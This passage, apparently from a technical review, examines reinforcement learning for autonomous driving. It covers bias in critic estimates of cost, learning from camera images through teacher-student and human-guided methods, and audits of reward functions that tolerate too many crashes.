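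Researchers who use these corrections for driving also add other measures against rare dangers. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic*, control a car's acceleration with TD3 and its lane changes with D3QN, a variant of DQN that also counters overestimation. They argue that sudden cut-ins and emergency braking still remain under-explored, and they add a network that generates several possible paths for the vehicle in front. De Cooman and Suykens (2025), in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, use TD3 as a baseline for highway driving but restrict its actions to limits computed from braking distances, so an overrated action cannot take the car closer than those limits allow.

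### Why the correction reverses for danger

Some methods take collisions out of the reward and count them as a separate cost. A cost critic $Q_C$ estimates the total future cost, and the training objective is to maximize return while keeping the expected cost below a limit $d$. When the policy exceeds the limit, training moves the actor towards actions with low cost estimates, which are disproportionately actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

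Suppose both lines past the van have a true cost of 5, and the critic's estimate for each is 4 or 6 with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates averages 4.5. If a second critic scores the chosen line and the program again keeps the lower number, the average falls to 4.25, because the result is 6 only one time in eight. The table gives the average error for each way of scoring the chosen action.

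| Score used | Reward, actor picks the highest | Cost, actor picks the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| The critic that chose the action | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| An independent second critic | 0 | 0 |
| The lower of the two | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| The higher of the two | +0.75 | +0.25 |

A programmer who copies TD3's rule of taking the lower of two estimates into the cost critic therefore makes the underestimate 50% larger. The cautious choice for cost is the higher estimate. When collisions are penalties inside the reward, TD3's rule is already cautious, because underestimating a penalty means overestimating the return, and the rule takes the lower estimate of the return.

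Experience also corrects underestimates of danger more reliably than overestimates. If the critic underestimates the danger of a manoeuvre, the car tries it and the crash eventually raises the estimate. But the car may avoid a manoeuvre for good if the critic overestimates its danger, and then it never collects the data that would correct the error, so too much pessimism can leave the car waiting behind the van.

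### Measuring the underestimation

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured this bias in two established methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian. CPO keeps each policy update small and within the cost limit, while PID Lagrangian puts more weight on cost when the policy exceeds the limit. For various states, they compared the critic's estimate with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low.

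In the main experiments by Gao and colleagues, simulated robots had to reach a goal among eight hazards, circle an area without leaving it, or run without exceeding a speed limit. They trained each method for 10 million steps with six random seeds and a cost limit of 25. On two of the goal tasks, they also reversed TD3's approach by training two cost critics and using the higher estimate in the target. This reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, which they attribute to the remaining correlation between the two networks.

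Their own method, MICE, adds an extra cost in states that resemble recent trouble. It stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited, finds the ten that are most similar to the current state, and computes

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{\ell_j^2+\xi}}, \qquad \xi = 0.001$$

where $\ell_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th stored state. Before rescaling, the extra cost is about 3.2 if the current state coincides with all ten and 0.1 if it lies at a distance of 1 from each. The critic's target becomes

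$$y_C = c + \beta\, c^I + \gamma\, Q_C(s',a')$$

The weight $\beta$ rises when the critic's estimates fall below the costs observed in recent episodes, and drops when they exceed them.

With MICE, the estimation bias came close to zero, and the policies violated the cost limit less often than those of the other methods, at similar or better returns. Gao and colleagues then replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 everywhere. Returns fell, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3. Making the critic pessimistic everywhere worked less well than making it pessimistic near known hazards.

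The measured bias may not come entirely from the mechanism that Gao and colleagues describe. Their derivation concerns an actor that follows a critic's estimates for individual actions, as in TD3. CPO and PID Lagrangian learn from fresh data, and the cost critic in the published MICE algorithm estimates the value of a state under the current policy. Such a critic's estimates could also be too low simply because they start near zero and have not yet risen to the level of the costs.

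Their proof that the estimates converge to the true optimum assumes finitely many states, a lookup table in place of a neural network, and infinitely many visits to every state and action. It also requires the extra cost to shrink to zero, so the formula for $\beta$ contains the factor $\gamma^n$, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ is below 1% after 500 updates. The memory holds only hazards that the policy has already encountered. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that sampling unsafe states is prohibitively expensive in autonomous driving, and suggest filling the memory from existing recordings.

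### Rare costs and a driving test

Li and colleagues found a similar bias in a method that learns from stored data. Their COX-Q builds on SAC and uses five reward critics and five cost critics in the style of TQC. It can drop the highest reward predictions and the lowest cost predictions. It also restricts exploration to keep the car from trying promising actions that would push the expected cost past the limit.

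Li and colleagues trained COX-Q on five navigation tasks with ten seeds each. Early in training, the critics underestimated the cost while the policies exceeded the limit. Removing the exploration rule on some of these tasks changed performance little. They conclude that when costs are rare, underestimation is the main bottleneck. This fits the idea that a cost critic underestimates danger partly because it has seen too few accidents. COX-Q's bias shrank to about zero later in training, even though they dropped no predictions on these tasks. They attribute this to pooling predictions from several critics.

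They also tested driving in three situations in the simulator SMARTS: overtaking on a two-lane highway, turning left at an intersection without traffic lights, and doing the same at a T-junction. The reward was the distance covered plus 30 points for reaching the goal. A collision, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side subtracted 10 points and ended the drive. After 512,000 training steps, each policy drove 2,000 test runs per situation. The table shows the number of collisions, with runs that timed out in brackets.

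| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID Lagrangian | 331 (0) | 183 (0) | 195 (0) |
| SAC with Lagrangian | 194 (2) | 33 (0) | 55 (0) |
| CAL (cautious cost estimates) | 186 (1) | 23 (1) | 36 (17) |
| ORAC with TQC critics | 97 (887) | 18 (12) | 28 (86) |
| COX-Q | 99 (0) | 12 (0) | 21 (5) |

ORAC is an earlier method that explores towards high reward and low cost without COX-Q's restriction. The collision counts of ORAC and COX-Q are close enough that chance in the test runs could explain the differences. Their timeouts in overtaking differ far more, 887 against none. Training took so long that Li and colleagues trained each method only once, so another seed might change the ranking.

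The driving test also provides little evidence about whether dropping low predictions of cost works, because COX-Q dropped none in that test. Instead, it guarded against underestimating cost by training the actor on a deliberately high estimate, as CAL and ORAC also do. Li and colleagues measured the bias of the cost estimates in the navigation tasks but not in the driving test.

None of the policies met the cost limit. Li and colleagues set it at 0.01 per drive to push the cost as low as possible. Each violation has a cost of 10, so the limit allows about one violation in 1,000 drives. COX-Q had 7 violations per 1,000 drives at the intersection, 10.5 at the T-junction and 51.5 when overtaking. Overtaking was especially hard because the other cars in the simulator changed lanes instantly and without signalling.

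## Data efficiency and learning from camera images

Fujimoto and colleagues measured critic errors on simulated robots, whose networks took a short list of joint angles and speeds as input. Driving from cameras is harder because the policy must locate the road and pedestrians in the images before it can evaluate any action. The same algorithm usually needs far more driving to learn from images than from a list of positions.

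Data efficiency is about how much driving a method needs to reach a given return. If $\pi_n$ is the policy after $n$ simulator steps and $J^*$ is the return wanted, the number of steps needed is

$$N(J^*) = \min\{\,n : J(\pi_n) \ge J^*\,\}$$

The smaller this number, the more efficient the method. The formula does not include the crash rate, so two equally efficient methods can crash at very different rates.

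### Why pictures slow learning

At every step, CARLA's original reinforcement learner received two images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 14,112 pixels in total, and one number, the reward. If the car clips a pedestrian and loses 10 points, the penalty contains no information about which pixels mattered. The pedestrian may have covered 50 of them, while the rest contained a tree's shadow and a red shop front. The network needs many crashes against different backgrounds to learn that pedestrians matter and shop fronts don't. Learning from labelled photographs is easier because someone has drawn a box around each pedestrian.

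The critic's targets add to the difficulty because each includes an estimate of the next state's value, which relies on the same half-trained vision. If the critic can't yet tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, its target for the preceding state is wrong too. The correct value also changes as the policy improves, whereas a label in supervised learning, such as the box around a pedestrian in a photograph, stays fixed. A view of a junction may be worth 10 points while the car usually crashes there and 50 once it has learned to turn, so the network has to keep relearning the value of the same image.

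Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) pointed out in *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* that a raw image also records textures, weather and lighting, and that the training data must cover enough variation in each for the policy to generalise. They thought reinforcement learning on raw sensor data could hardly work for city driving.

### The same training on images and on exact state

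*Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of learning from camera images while keeping everything else nearly the same. The policies were trained with PPO in self-play, where copies of the policy drive the other vehicles. One policy, Alberti, received four small camera views of 96 by 54 pixels. A second policy received the positions of nearby road users, the lane geometry and the traffic light states directly from the simulator. To make the comparison fair, the researchers did not give it other vehicles' speeds or the car's exact offset from the lane centre. Each policy trained for 50 billion steps, which was about 35 million kilometres of driving for Alberti. The table gives results in traffic of the same density as in training.

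| | Camera views | Exact state |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision rate | 0.060 | 0.037 |
| Off-road rate | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Red-light violation rate | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| Goals reached | 11.2 | 12.8 |
| Km per infraction | 11.6 | 27.0 |

Alberti stays on the road as well as its counterpart but runs red lights about six times as often. Yin and colleagues suggest this is because a traffic light covers only a few pixels. They also trained Alberti at five resolutions for 10 billion steps each. They report that the safety measures stayed stable, while goals reached and distance per infraction improved. If red-light violations were among those stable measures, small images can't be the whole explanation.

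The gap in collision rate between Alberti and its counterpart is probably real. A third policy, which kept the withheld inputs, had a collision rate of 0.043. Extra information should not make a driver worse, so a difference of 0.006 between runs probably means little, but the gap is nearly four times that. Alberti's results were still improving at 50 billion steps, and the experiment does not show how many more it would need to close the gap.

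The ranking reversed on unfamiliar roads. In road layouts taken from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, Alberti reached 86% of its goals with a collision rate of 0.006, while its counterpart reached 59% with a rate of 0.029. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the inputs, because lane spacing and other raw distances differ between CARLA's maps and real streets, while the rendered views look very similar.

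Those views are simple drawings, with boxes for cars, discs for traffic lights, and no textures or lighting. They leave out most of the variation that Chen and colleagues blamed for slow learning, so learning from real camera images would probably take more training data than this experiment suggests.

### Compressing the picture first

One remedy is to train the vision part separately, before using any driving reward. Chen and colleagues drew bird's-eye pictures of the map, the planned route and the recent positions of nearby vehicles, shrank them to 64 by 64 pixels, and trained an autoencoder on 50,000 of them. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a short code, here 64 numbers, and learns to redraw the picture from the code, so it needs neither labels nor rewards. A simple controller collected the pictures, and it didn't need to drive well. TD3, SAC and a variant of DQN then learned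 from the codes to get through a busy CARLA roundabout. Chen and colleagues report that their method solved the task well and clearly beat the baseline.

An encoder can reconstruct an image accurately and still lose what matters for driving. The bird's-eye image is 64 pixels across and covers 40 metres, so each pixel is about 63 centimetres wide and a pedestrian fills roughly one pixel out of 4,096. Leaving the pedestrian out of the code hardly increases the reconstruction error, but a policy that learns from such codes could not brake for a pedestrian. A car covers about 20 pixels, so a roundabout full of cars is an easier test. The method also relies on another system to detect the vehicles, so it avoids the hardest part of learning from cameras.

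Newer encoders learn from other vision networks. *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at the car maker Xiaomi, trained an encoder on web images and driving scenes to reproduce the internal features of four large vision networks. One of the four is good at outlining objects, for example, and another at judging depth. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short planned paths in recorded traffic, the researchers' camera-based planner scored 94.4 out of 100 with the new encoder and 93.9 when DINOv3, one of the four networks, replaced it. The paper gives one score per encoder, so it is hard to say how much of the half-point difference is chance.

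Two other techniques help the network learn more from each image. Image augmentation makes altered copies of a frame, shifted by a few pixels or slightly darkened, and trains the network to treat them alike. This discourages it from relying on exact positions or brightness, though too large a shift can push a distant traffic light out of the frame. An auxiliary loss trains the network on a second task, such as predicting depth or matching another network's features, which gives it more detailed feedback than a reward does.

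In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) tested an auxiliary loss on a planner that had learned to drive from drawn pictures and now had to use photographs. They paired each photograph with a drawing of the same scene and trained the vision part to produce the same plan and the same internal features for both. The planner scored 33.2 with the feature matching and 18.5 without it in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings. The policy had already learned to drive, so the result does not show whether such a loss speeds up reinforcement learning. The drawings also leave out debris, unusual obstacles and weather, so matching their features can't teach a network to recognise these.

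### Practice in a learned model of traffic

A world model is a network that learns from recordings to predict what happens next. A policy can then train inside the model, which reduces the need for real or simulated drives. *CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model that predicts which of 1,024 typical movements each vehicle in a scene will make over the next half second.

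The planner first learned to imitate recorded human drivers. It then trained in the world model with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, which directly makes the actions in well-rewarded drives more likely. A drive without a collision earned up to 1 point for progress, and a collision incurred a 1-point penalty. A further penalty kept the policy close to the one learned by imitation. Before each move, a separate network predicted whether the move would soon lead to a collision, and if so the planner proposed another.

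Guo and colleagues report a collision rate more than 20% below that of other learned planners in Waymax, a simulator that uses Waymo's recordings. This result is for the whole system, so the practice drives may account for only part of the reduction. The planner takes positions and maps as input, so its world model reduces the driving experience it needs but doesn't address the problem of learning from camera images.

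A world model can reproduce only the kinds of behaviour it has learned. If no cyclist falls over in the recordings, cyclists in the practice drives are unlikely to fall over either. The policy can also learn bad habits from the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that traffic always brakes for a car that cuts in, the policy will learn that cutting in is safe.

### Demonstrations and live guidance

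Demonstrations from human drivers can let a policy skip the early stage of training in which it drives at random. *Pre-trained Transformer-Enabled Strategies with Human-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) first trained an actor to copy human steering and pedal use from simplified images, then continued training it with TD3 while a person watched and could take over. The demonstrations did not have to be expert, because they only had to give the actor a reasonable starting point.

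A policy trained only to copy human driving can fail badly. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) recorded an hour of driving by a person who completed 98% of routes in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator. A network trained to copy the recording completed 1% of the test routes. Once it made a small mistake, it was in a situation the recording did not cover, and its next mistake took it further from the recorded driving.

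Their own method, HACO, uses the person while the policy is driving. The person watches and takes the wheel when something is about to go wrong. HACO uses no reward at all. Instead, it trains a critic to rate the person's action $a_h$ above the action $a_n$ that the policy wanted to take:

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,I(s,a_n)\,\big(Q_\phi(s,a_n) - Q_\phi(s,a_h)\big)\,\big]$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the person took over and 0 otherwise. A second critic estimates the cost of future takeovers, and the actor learns to keep that cost low. When Li and colleagues removed the second critic, the policy learned to drive straight toward the edge of the road to provoke takeovers, because they led to states with high values.

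HACO needed 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person was in control for roughly 8,300 of those steps. The resulting policy completed 83% of the test routes. SAC, with a collision penalty in its reward, completed 82% after a million steps. Both policies received distance measurements similar to those from a laser scanner. In a smaller CARLA experiment with top-down images, HACO completed 35% of routes after 8,000 steps, which matched PPO's result after 500,000 steps.

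The habits of the person who intervenes during training carry over to the policy. People usually intervene by slowing the car down, and Li and colleagues found that their policy drove slowly and often gave way at junctions. The person also has to pay close attention throughout, which limits how long such training can last.

### A teacher with exact knowledge

The most successful recent camera policies learn from a teacher policy that has already learned to drive from exact simulator state. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's behaviour from images. This avoids both problems with learning from images, because the student is given a whole path for each image instead of a single reward, and that path stays the same throughout training because the teacher is no longer learning.

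Rowe and colleagues trained a small teacher with PPO in self-play for 25 billion steps. A student then drove every car in the simulator using rendered camera views, while the teacher supplied the path it would have taken from each position the student reached. The driving score was the completion rate minus the collision and off-road rates. The student passed a score of 60 in roughly 1/3,000 of the steps needed by a policy that learned from the same kind of images by reinforcement learning alone.

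That comparison leaves out the teacher's 25 billion steps. If they are included, the method may save no driving experience. It does save computing time, because each step takes little computation for a small network that doesn't process images.

DriveZero also starts with a PPO teacher. He, Hu and colleagues trained it in 196,608 simulated worlds at once on 96 graphics processors for about 21 hours. With 110 steps per world in each of 2,400 updates, that comes to about 52 billion steps, or 330 years of driving. The student saw camera images from about 100,000 recorded scenes and learned the path the teacher would have taken in each, without ever driving during training.

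The teacher takes a destination as part of its input, so it can supply paths for turns that the human driver never made. On NAVSIM, students scored 93.9 when they learned from human paths and 93.6 when they learned from the teacher's paths to the original destinations. Adding new destinations raised the score to 94.4. DriveZero's advantage over imitating people therefore came from the extra destinations.

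HUGSIM is a harder test because the planner controls the car throughout. The planner in the first row, DrivoR, imitates human paths. Rowe and colleagues used the same design for their student.

| Camera-based planner | Learned from | Route completion | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | Human paths | 49.8% | 35.7 |
| Rowe and colleagues' student | Teacher, while driving | 50.1% | 38.5 |
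| DriveZero | Teacher, on recorded scenes | 53.9% | 39.4 |
| DriveZero with 237,000 extra simulated scenes | Teacher, on both kinds of scene | 54.5% | 46.6 |

Even the best of these planners covers little more than half of its route on average. Rowe and colleagues also found that their student planner collided at much lower speeds than DrivoR, at 1.95 metres per second against 5.27. Slower collisions are less harmful, but these speeds do not measure how often either planner crashed.

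He, Hu and colleagues report that DriveZero, with the extra scenes, scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, above the human driver's 94.8. Its lead came from making more progress, where it scored 92.5 against the human's 87.5. It scored lower than the human on both safety components, with 99.2 against 100 for avoiding collisions and 97.3 against 100 for keeping a safe time gap. Some of the human's safety advantage is built into the test, because the other road users in the recording were reacting to the human's path.

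The student also can't see everything that its teacher uses. Suppose a building hides a side street. The teacher drives at 30 km/h when the street is empty and at 10 km/h when a car is coming, which happens one time in a hundred. The student's picture $o$ is the same in both cases. If it minimises squared error, the best it can do is learn the teacher's average:

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(s)\mid o\big] = 0.99\times 30 + 0.01\times 10 = 29.8\ \text{km/h}$$

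That is far too fast on the hundredth occasion. Minimising absolute error, as DriveZero does, would give the median, which is exactly 30. DriveZero proposes 64 paths, so one could be the slow path, but the network that chooses among them can't detect the hidden car either.

Yin and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in policies that learn from exact state. In 88,000 tests across 16 scenes, they removed one road user and checked whether each policy's braking changed. Removing a fully hidden road user affected the exact-state policy but not Alberti. At blind corners with nobody behind them, the exact-state policy sped up, while Alberti drove as slowly as it did when a car was hidden there. Yin and colleagues expect a student to inherit such behaviour from its teacher, but they did not train one to check. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their system.

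### Whether current systems still use twin critics

Of the four 2026 systems in this section, CorrectionPlanner trains its driving policy with REINFORCE, while Alberti and the teachers in the two teacher-student systems use PPO. None of the four trains its driving policy with twin critics. CorrectionPlanner starts with imitation and continues with a policy-gradient method. The two teacher-student systems use a policy-gradient method first and then imitation, and Alberti uses no imitation.

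Twin critics remain common in smaller studies, such as the 2026 experiments in which Huang and colleagues trained SAC in CARLA. Simulator speed probably explains much of the split. Methods with twin critics reuse stored data, which helps when steps are slow to produce. The six-algorithm comparison in CARLA trained each algorithm for a million steps. Pictura can produce that many in about two seconds on a single graphics processor, so it matters less there that PPO discards its data.

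PPO also has less need for a second critic, because its actor is not trained to maximise the critic's estimates for individual actions. But the critic's overestimates can become a problem again when a system uses the critic to choose actions. At test time, one version of DriveZero's teacher samples up to 64 actions, simulates five steps after each, and adds the critic's estimate of what follows. Picking the highest total favours actions that the critic overrates, as with the two lines past the parked van. He, Hu and colleagues therefore replace the default action only if another beats it by a set margin. The search raised the average score on their driving benchmark from 93.0 to 93.6.

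### Fewer crashes in training and afterwards

If $c(\pi_k)$ is the chance that the policy crashes at training step $k$, the expected number of crashes over $N$ steps is

$$C_{\text{train}} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} c(\pi_k)$$

A more efficient method makes $N$ smaller, which tends to reduce this sum. The crash rate after training is only the last term, $c(\pi_N)$, which may not change.

The MetaDrive experiments by Li and colleagues report both quantities:

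| | SAC with collision penalty | HACO | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1,000,000 | 30,000 | – |
| Collisions in training | 2,768 | 30 | – |
| Collisions per test drive | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Test routes completed | 82% | 83% | 98% |

HACO had about 92 times fewer collisions than SAC during training, mostly because it trained for a thirty-third of the steps. It also had fewer collisions per thousand steps, 1.0 against SAC's 2.8. Having fewer collisions during training is a large benefit for anyone who trains with a real car. The finished policies, however, crashed about equally often, and nearly five times as often as the human. HACO's results varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.31 collisions per drive against 1.18 for SAC, so a team that trains only once could better predict how its policy will perform. But these figures come from only three HACO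 runs and five SAC runs.

The CARLA experiment with top-down images seems to contradict this. HACO and PPO completed the same share of routes and earned nearly the same return, but HACO had 11.8 safety violations in testing and PPO had 80.8. This is likely because PPO's reward, as Li and colleagues describe it, depended on speed and progress along the road, while HACO learned from a person who stepped in to prevent accidents. In MetaDrive, where SAC's reward penalised collisions, HACO had no advantage in testing. The person's judgement probably made the difference in CARLA, and it might have worked just as well spread over more steps.

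Data-efficient training can reduce the chance of encountering a rare danger because it uses fewer steps. If a pedestrian walks out from behind a van on average once per million training steps, a run of 30,000 steps has about a 3% chance of including this event, compared with 63% for a run of a million.

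## What the reward function counts as good driving

Accurate critics and more driving experience make a policy safer only if the reward function gives more reward for safer driving. Researchers say a reward function "prefers" one drive to another if the first has the higher return.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, examined whether published reward functions prefer the drives that people would prefer. They reviewed 19 papers, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten of these closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and stopping conditions, so they wrote to the researchers for the rest. They then applied eight checks wherever they had enough information:

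| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewarding behaviour instead of outcomes, with no guarantee that this is harmless | At least 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| 2. Preference order | Preferring a drive that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Accepting more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Loopholes | Encouraging a bad habit that policies learn | One mild case |
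| 5. Missing attributes | Leaving out an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Counting one outcome twice | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Tuning the reward until the policy looks good | 8 of 8 |
| 8. Incomplete description | Not publishing the full problem | 9 of 10 |

A reward function that fails any of the first five checks has a fault, while failing one of the last three is a warning. The result for missing attributes depends heavily on judgement, because Knox and colleagues compared each reward function with their own list of eight things that matter in driving, such as progress, collisions, obeying the law and passenger experience. Every reward function lacked at least one of the eight.

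### Rewards for behaviour instead of outcomes

Reward shaping speeds up learning by adding reward for behaviour that the designer expects to help. If a car is rewarded only when it reaches its destination after five minutes, that reward provides little information about which of its 3,000 steering decisions mattered. An added reward for staying near the lane centre provides feedback on each one.

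The reward functions in the audited papers favoured behaviours such as keeping to the lane centre, overtaking, steering straight and not changing lanes. Each behaviour is usually sensible but sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Delavari and colleagues list another common term, a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car would also receive.

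Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. In the best-known one, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, the designer gives every state a score $\Phi$ and adds the discounted change in that score to the reward:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole drive the intermediate scores cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

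If $\Phi$ is zero wherever a drive can end, the total shaping reward depends only on the starting state, so the policy can't increase it by driving differently. The sidewalk term in CARLA's 2017 reward works much like this and shares the method's main limit. The car regains the lost points when it leaves the sidewalk, so the term does almost nothing to deter a short cut along it. A designer who wants to forbid such short cuts has to put a lasting penalty in the true reward.

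Eight of the ten closely studied papers used reward shaping, but none of them separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee.

A more recent experiment shows how shaping can go wrong. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, a well-known CARLA policy that learns with PPO. Roach's reward adds up terms for how close the car is to a desired speed, position and direction, all computed by hand-written rules. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step with no risk of a crash. Lights in CARLA are red for much longer than they are green, and some policies learned to stay still when the light turned green and wait for the next red. In many training runs, the policy eventually stopped doing this. But even a converged policy slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light,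 then sped up to 5 after passing it.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assumed that anyone would choose the parked car over a certain crash, but seven of the nine reward functions they could evaluate gave the drive that crashed a higher reward.

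CARLA's 2017 reward gives one point per metre, so a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route has earned about 500 points, while a parked car has earned none. According to the audit, damage ranges from 0 to 1 and its weight is 0.00002, so wrecking the car loses fewer points than driving a tenth of a millimetre earns. A penalty this small is unlikely to explain the low rate of pedestrian collisions in the original experiments, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggested was due to a large collision penalty.

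The reward function that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka used for their CARLA roundabout subtracts 10 points for a collision. A car driving at 5 metres per second, the speed with the highest reward, gains 4.9 points every tenth of a second, so about 0.2 seconds of driving makes up for the penalty.

Penalties for lost time can make crashing score better than waiting, even when the car cannot make progress. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car whose path is blocked by an obstacle. A human would wait, but the penalties for waiting eventually add up to more than the penalty for a collision. Chen and colleagues' reward subtracts 0.1 points per step, or one point per second. If the parked van ahead never moves, hitting it loses fewer points than waiting for more than ten seconds.

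### The indifference point

A reward function can rank a certain crash below parking and still accept far too much risk. To measure how much, Knox and colleagues looked for the success rate at which driving and parking have the same expected return. If a share $p$ of trips succeeds and the rest end in a crash, then at this indifference point

$$G_{\text{park}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

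$$p = \frac{G_{\text{park}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

Take a 10-kilometre trip with one point per kilometre and a penalty of 10 for a crash. A successful trip earns 10 points and parking earns 0. A crash halfway earns 5 − 10 = −5. The indifference point is therefore

$$p = \frac{0-(-5)}{10-(-5)} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Out of three trips, one succeeds and covers 10 kilometres, while two crash after 5 kilometres each. Together they cover 20 kilometres with two crashes, or one crash per 10 kilometres. Any policy that crashes less often than this scores higher than one that keeps the car parked.

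For a reward this simple there is a short cut. If the car earns $g$ points per kilometre, loses $c$ points per crash and gets nothing for parking, its total return is zero when

$$g \times \text{kilometres} = c \times \text{crashes}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\text{kilometres}}{\text{crashes}} = \frac{c}{g}$$

The length of the trip doesn't affect the crash rate the reward tolerates, but it does affect the preference check. On a 30-kilometre trip, a crash halfway earns 15 − 10 = 5 points, which is more than parking earns. The same reward can therefore pass that check on short trips and fail it on long ones, even though it tolerates one crash per 10 kilometres on both. To require 100,000 kilometres per crash, the designer would need a penalty of 100,000 points.

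Two of the nine reward functions passed the preference check, but neither required safe driving. Knox and colleagues compared all nine with a rough estimate of the crash rate of a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, calculated by multiplying that age group's crash risk by 37. All nine allowed more frequent crashes than this. The strictest deducted 0.1 points for each step of driving and had a collision penalty that started at 500 points and rose with the square of the speed. A policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would still be acceptable under it.

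The comparison is rough, because the human figures count only crashes that police recorded, while simulators also register light contact. Also, one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where road safety isn't a goal. But these problems probably don't account for a factor of 2,000.

The test only compares driving with parking, so a reward can fail it and still score careful drivers above careless ones. In the 10-kilometre example, a policy that never crashes earns 10 points per trip, while one that crashes on every tenth trip averages 8.5. Training will favour the policy that never crashes, unless driving that carefully loses more than 1.5 points per trip in other ways.

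### Failures of learning and failures of specification

When a trained policy crashes, researchers can compare its return with that of a safer policy under the same reward function. If the safer policy scores higher, the learner failed to find it, and a more accurate critic, better exploration or more data might help. If the crashing policy scores higher, the problem is the reward function.

A policy that completes only one in five of the 10-kilometre trips averages −2 points. Parking would have scored higher, so the learning algorithm has failed. But if training settles on the brisk policy A from the earlier example, which sometimes crashes yet outscores the careful policy B, the algorithm has worked and the fault is in the designer's reward function. DeepMind (2020) makes the same distinction when it attributes policies that exploit loopholes to a badly specified task rather than a flaw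 in the learning algorithm.

SAC's failed routes in the six-algorithm comparison were probably failures of learning, because each one reduced its reward and TQC completed more routes under the same conditions. By contrast, the car that barely moved in Huang and colleagues' experiments did what its reward favoured, since that reward depended only on collisions.

Researchers often omit the figures needed for this comparison. Of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping, only three reported the return of their trained policies. The others reported measures such as success rate, which can show that a policy drives badly but not why. When no learned policy drives safely enough for the comparison, researchers can use a hand-written controller instead.

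### Why designers keep the collision penalty small

A collision penalty large enough to demand human-level safety could teach the car not to move. Early in training, the car crashes so often that parking earns more reward than driving, but it can't improve while parked. CARLA's original reinforcement learner hit another car every 0.58 kilometres. If the reward is one point per kilometre, any collision penalty above 0.58 points would make parking better than driving at that crash rate. A penalty of 100,000 points is about 170,000 times that threshold. Large, rare penalties also make the training signal noisier.

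Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they argue that it is a problem of training and should not determine what the reward counts as acceptable. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it as the policy improves:

$$R_k = R_{\text{other}} - w_k\,c\,\mathbb{1}[\text{collision}], \qquad w_k \text{ rising to } 1$$

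Here $c$ is the penalty the designer intends, and the reduced weight is temporary shaping. Once $w_k$ reaches 1, the learner is training on the true reward. If the policy then goes back to parking, it isn't yet safe enough to drive by the designer's standard.

Knox and colleagues did not test this schedule, and other experiments offer only indirect evidence. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that policies trained with purely negative rewards converged to speeds near zero. But those rewards gave nothing for progress, so staying parked would have been the best policy whatever the size of the penalty. Another hand-designed reward in the same paper fits the objection better. Its large safety penalties led to comfortable but often overly conservative driving.

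Some evidence also supports starting from a competent policy. Jaeger and colleagues discuss an earlier system that learned to drive even though its reward consisted only of penalties for collisions and leaving the road. They attribute this partly to its additional training on human driving. The other reason they give applies only to simulators that replay recorded traffic, where the other cars don't react and will hit a car that stands still.

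### Tuning the reward by trial and error

Most designers choose their penalties by trial and error. They write a reward function, train a policy, watch it drive, change the weights and repeat until they are satisfied. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. This can hide a badly specified reward function, because the designer stops at the first weights that give good-looking results with one algorithm and one length of training.

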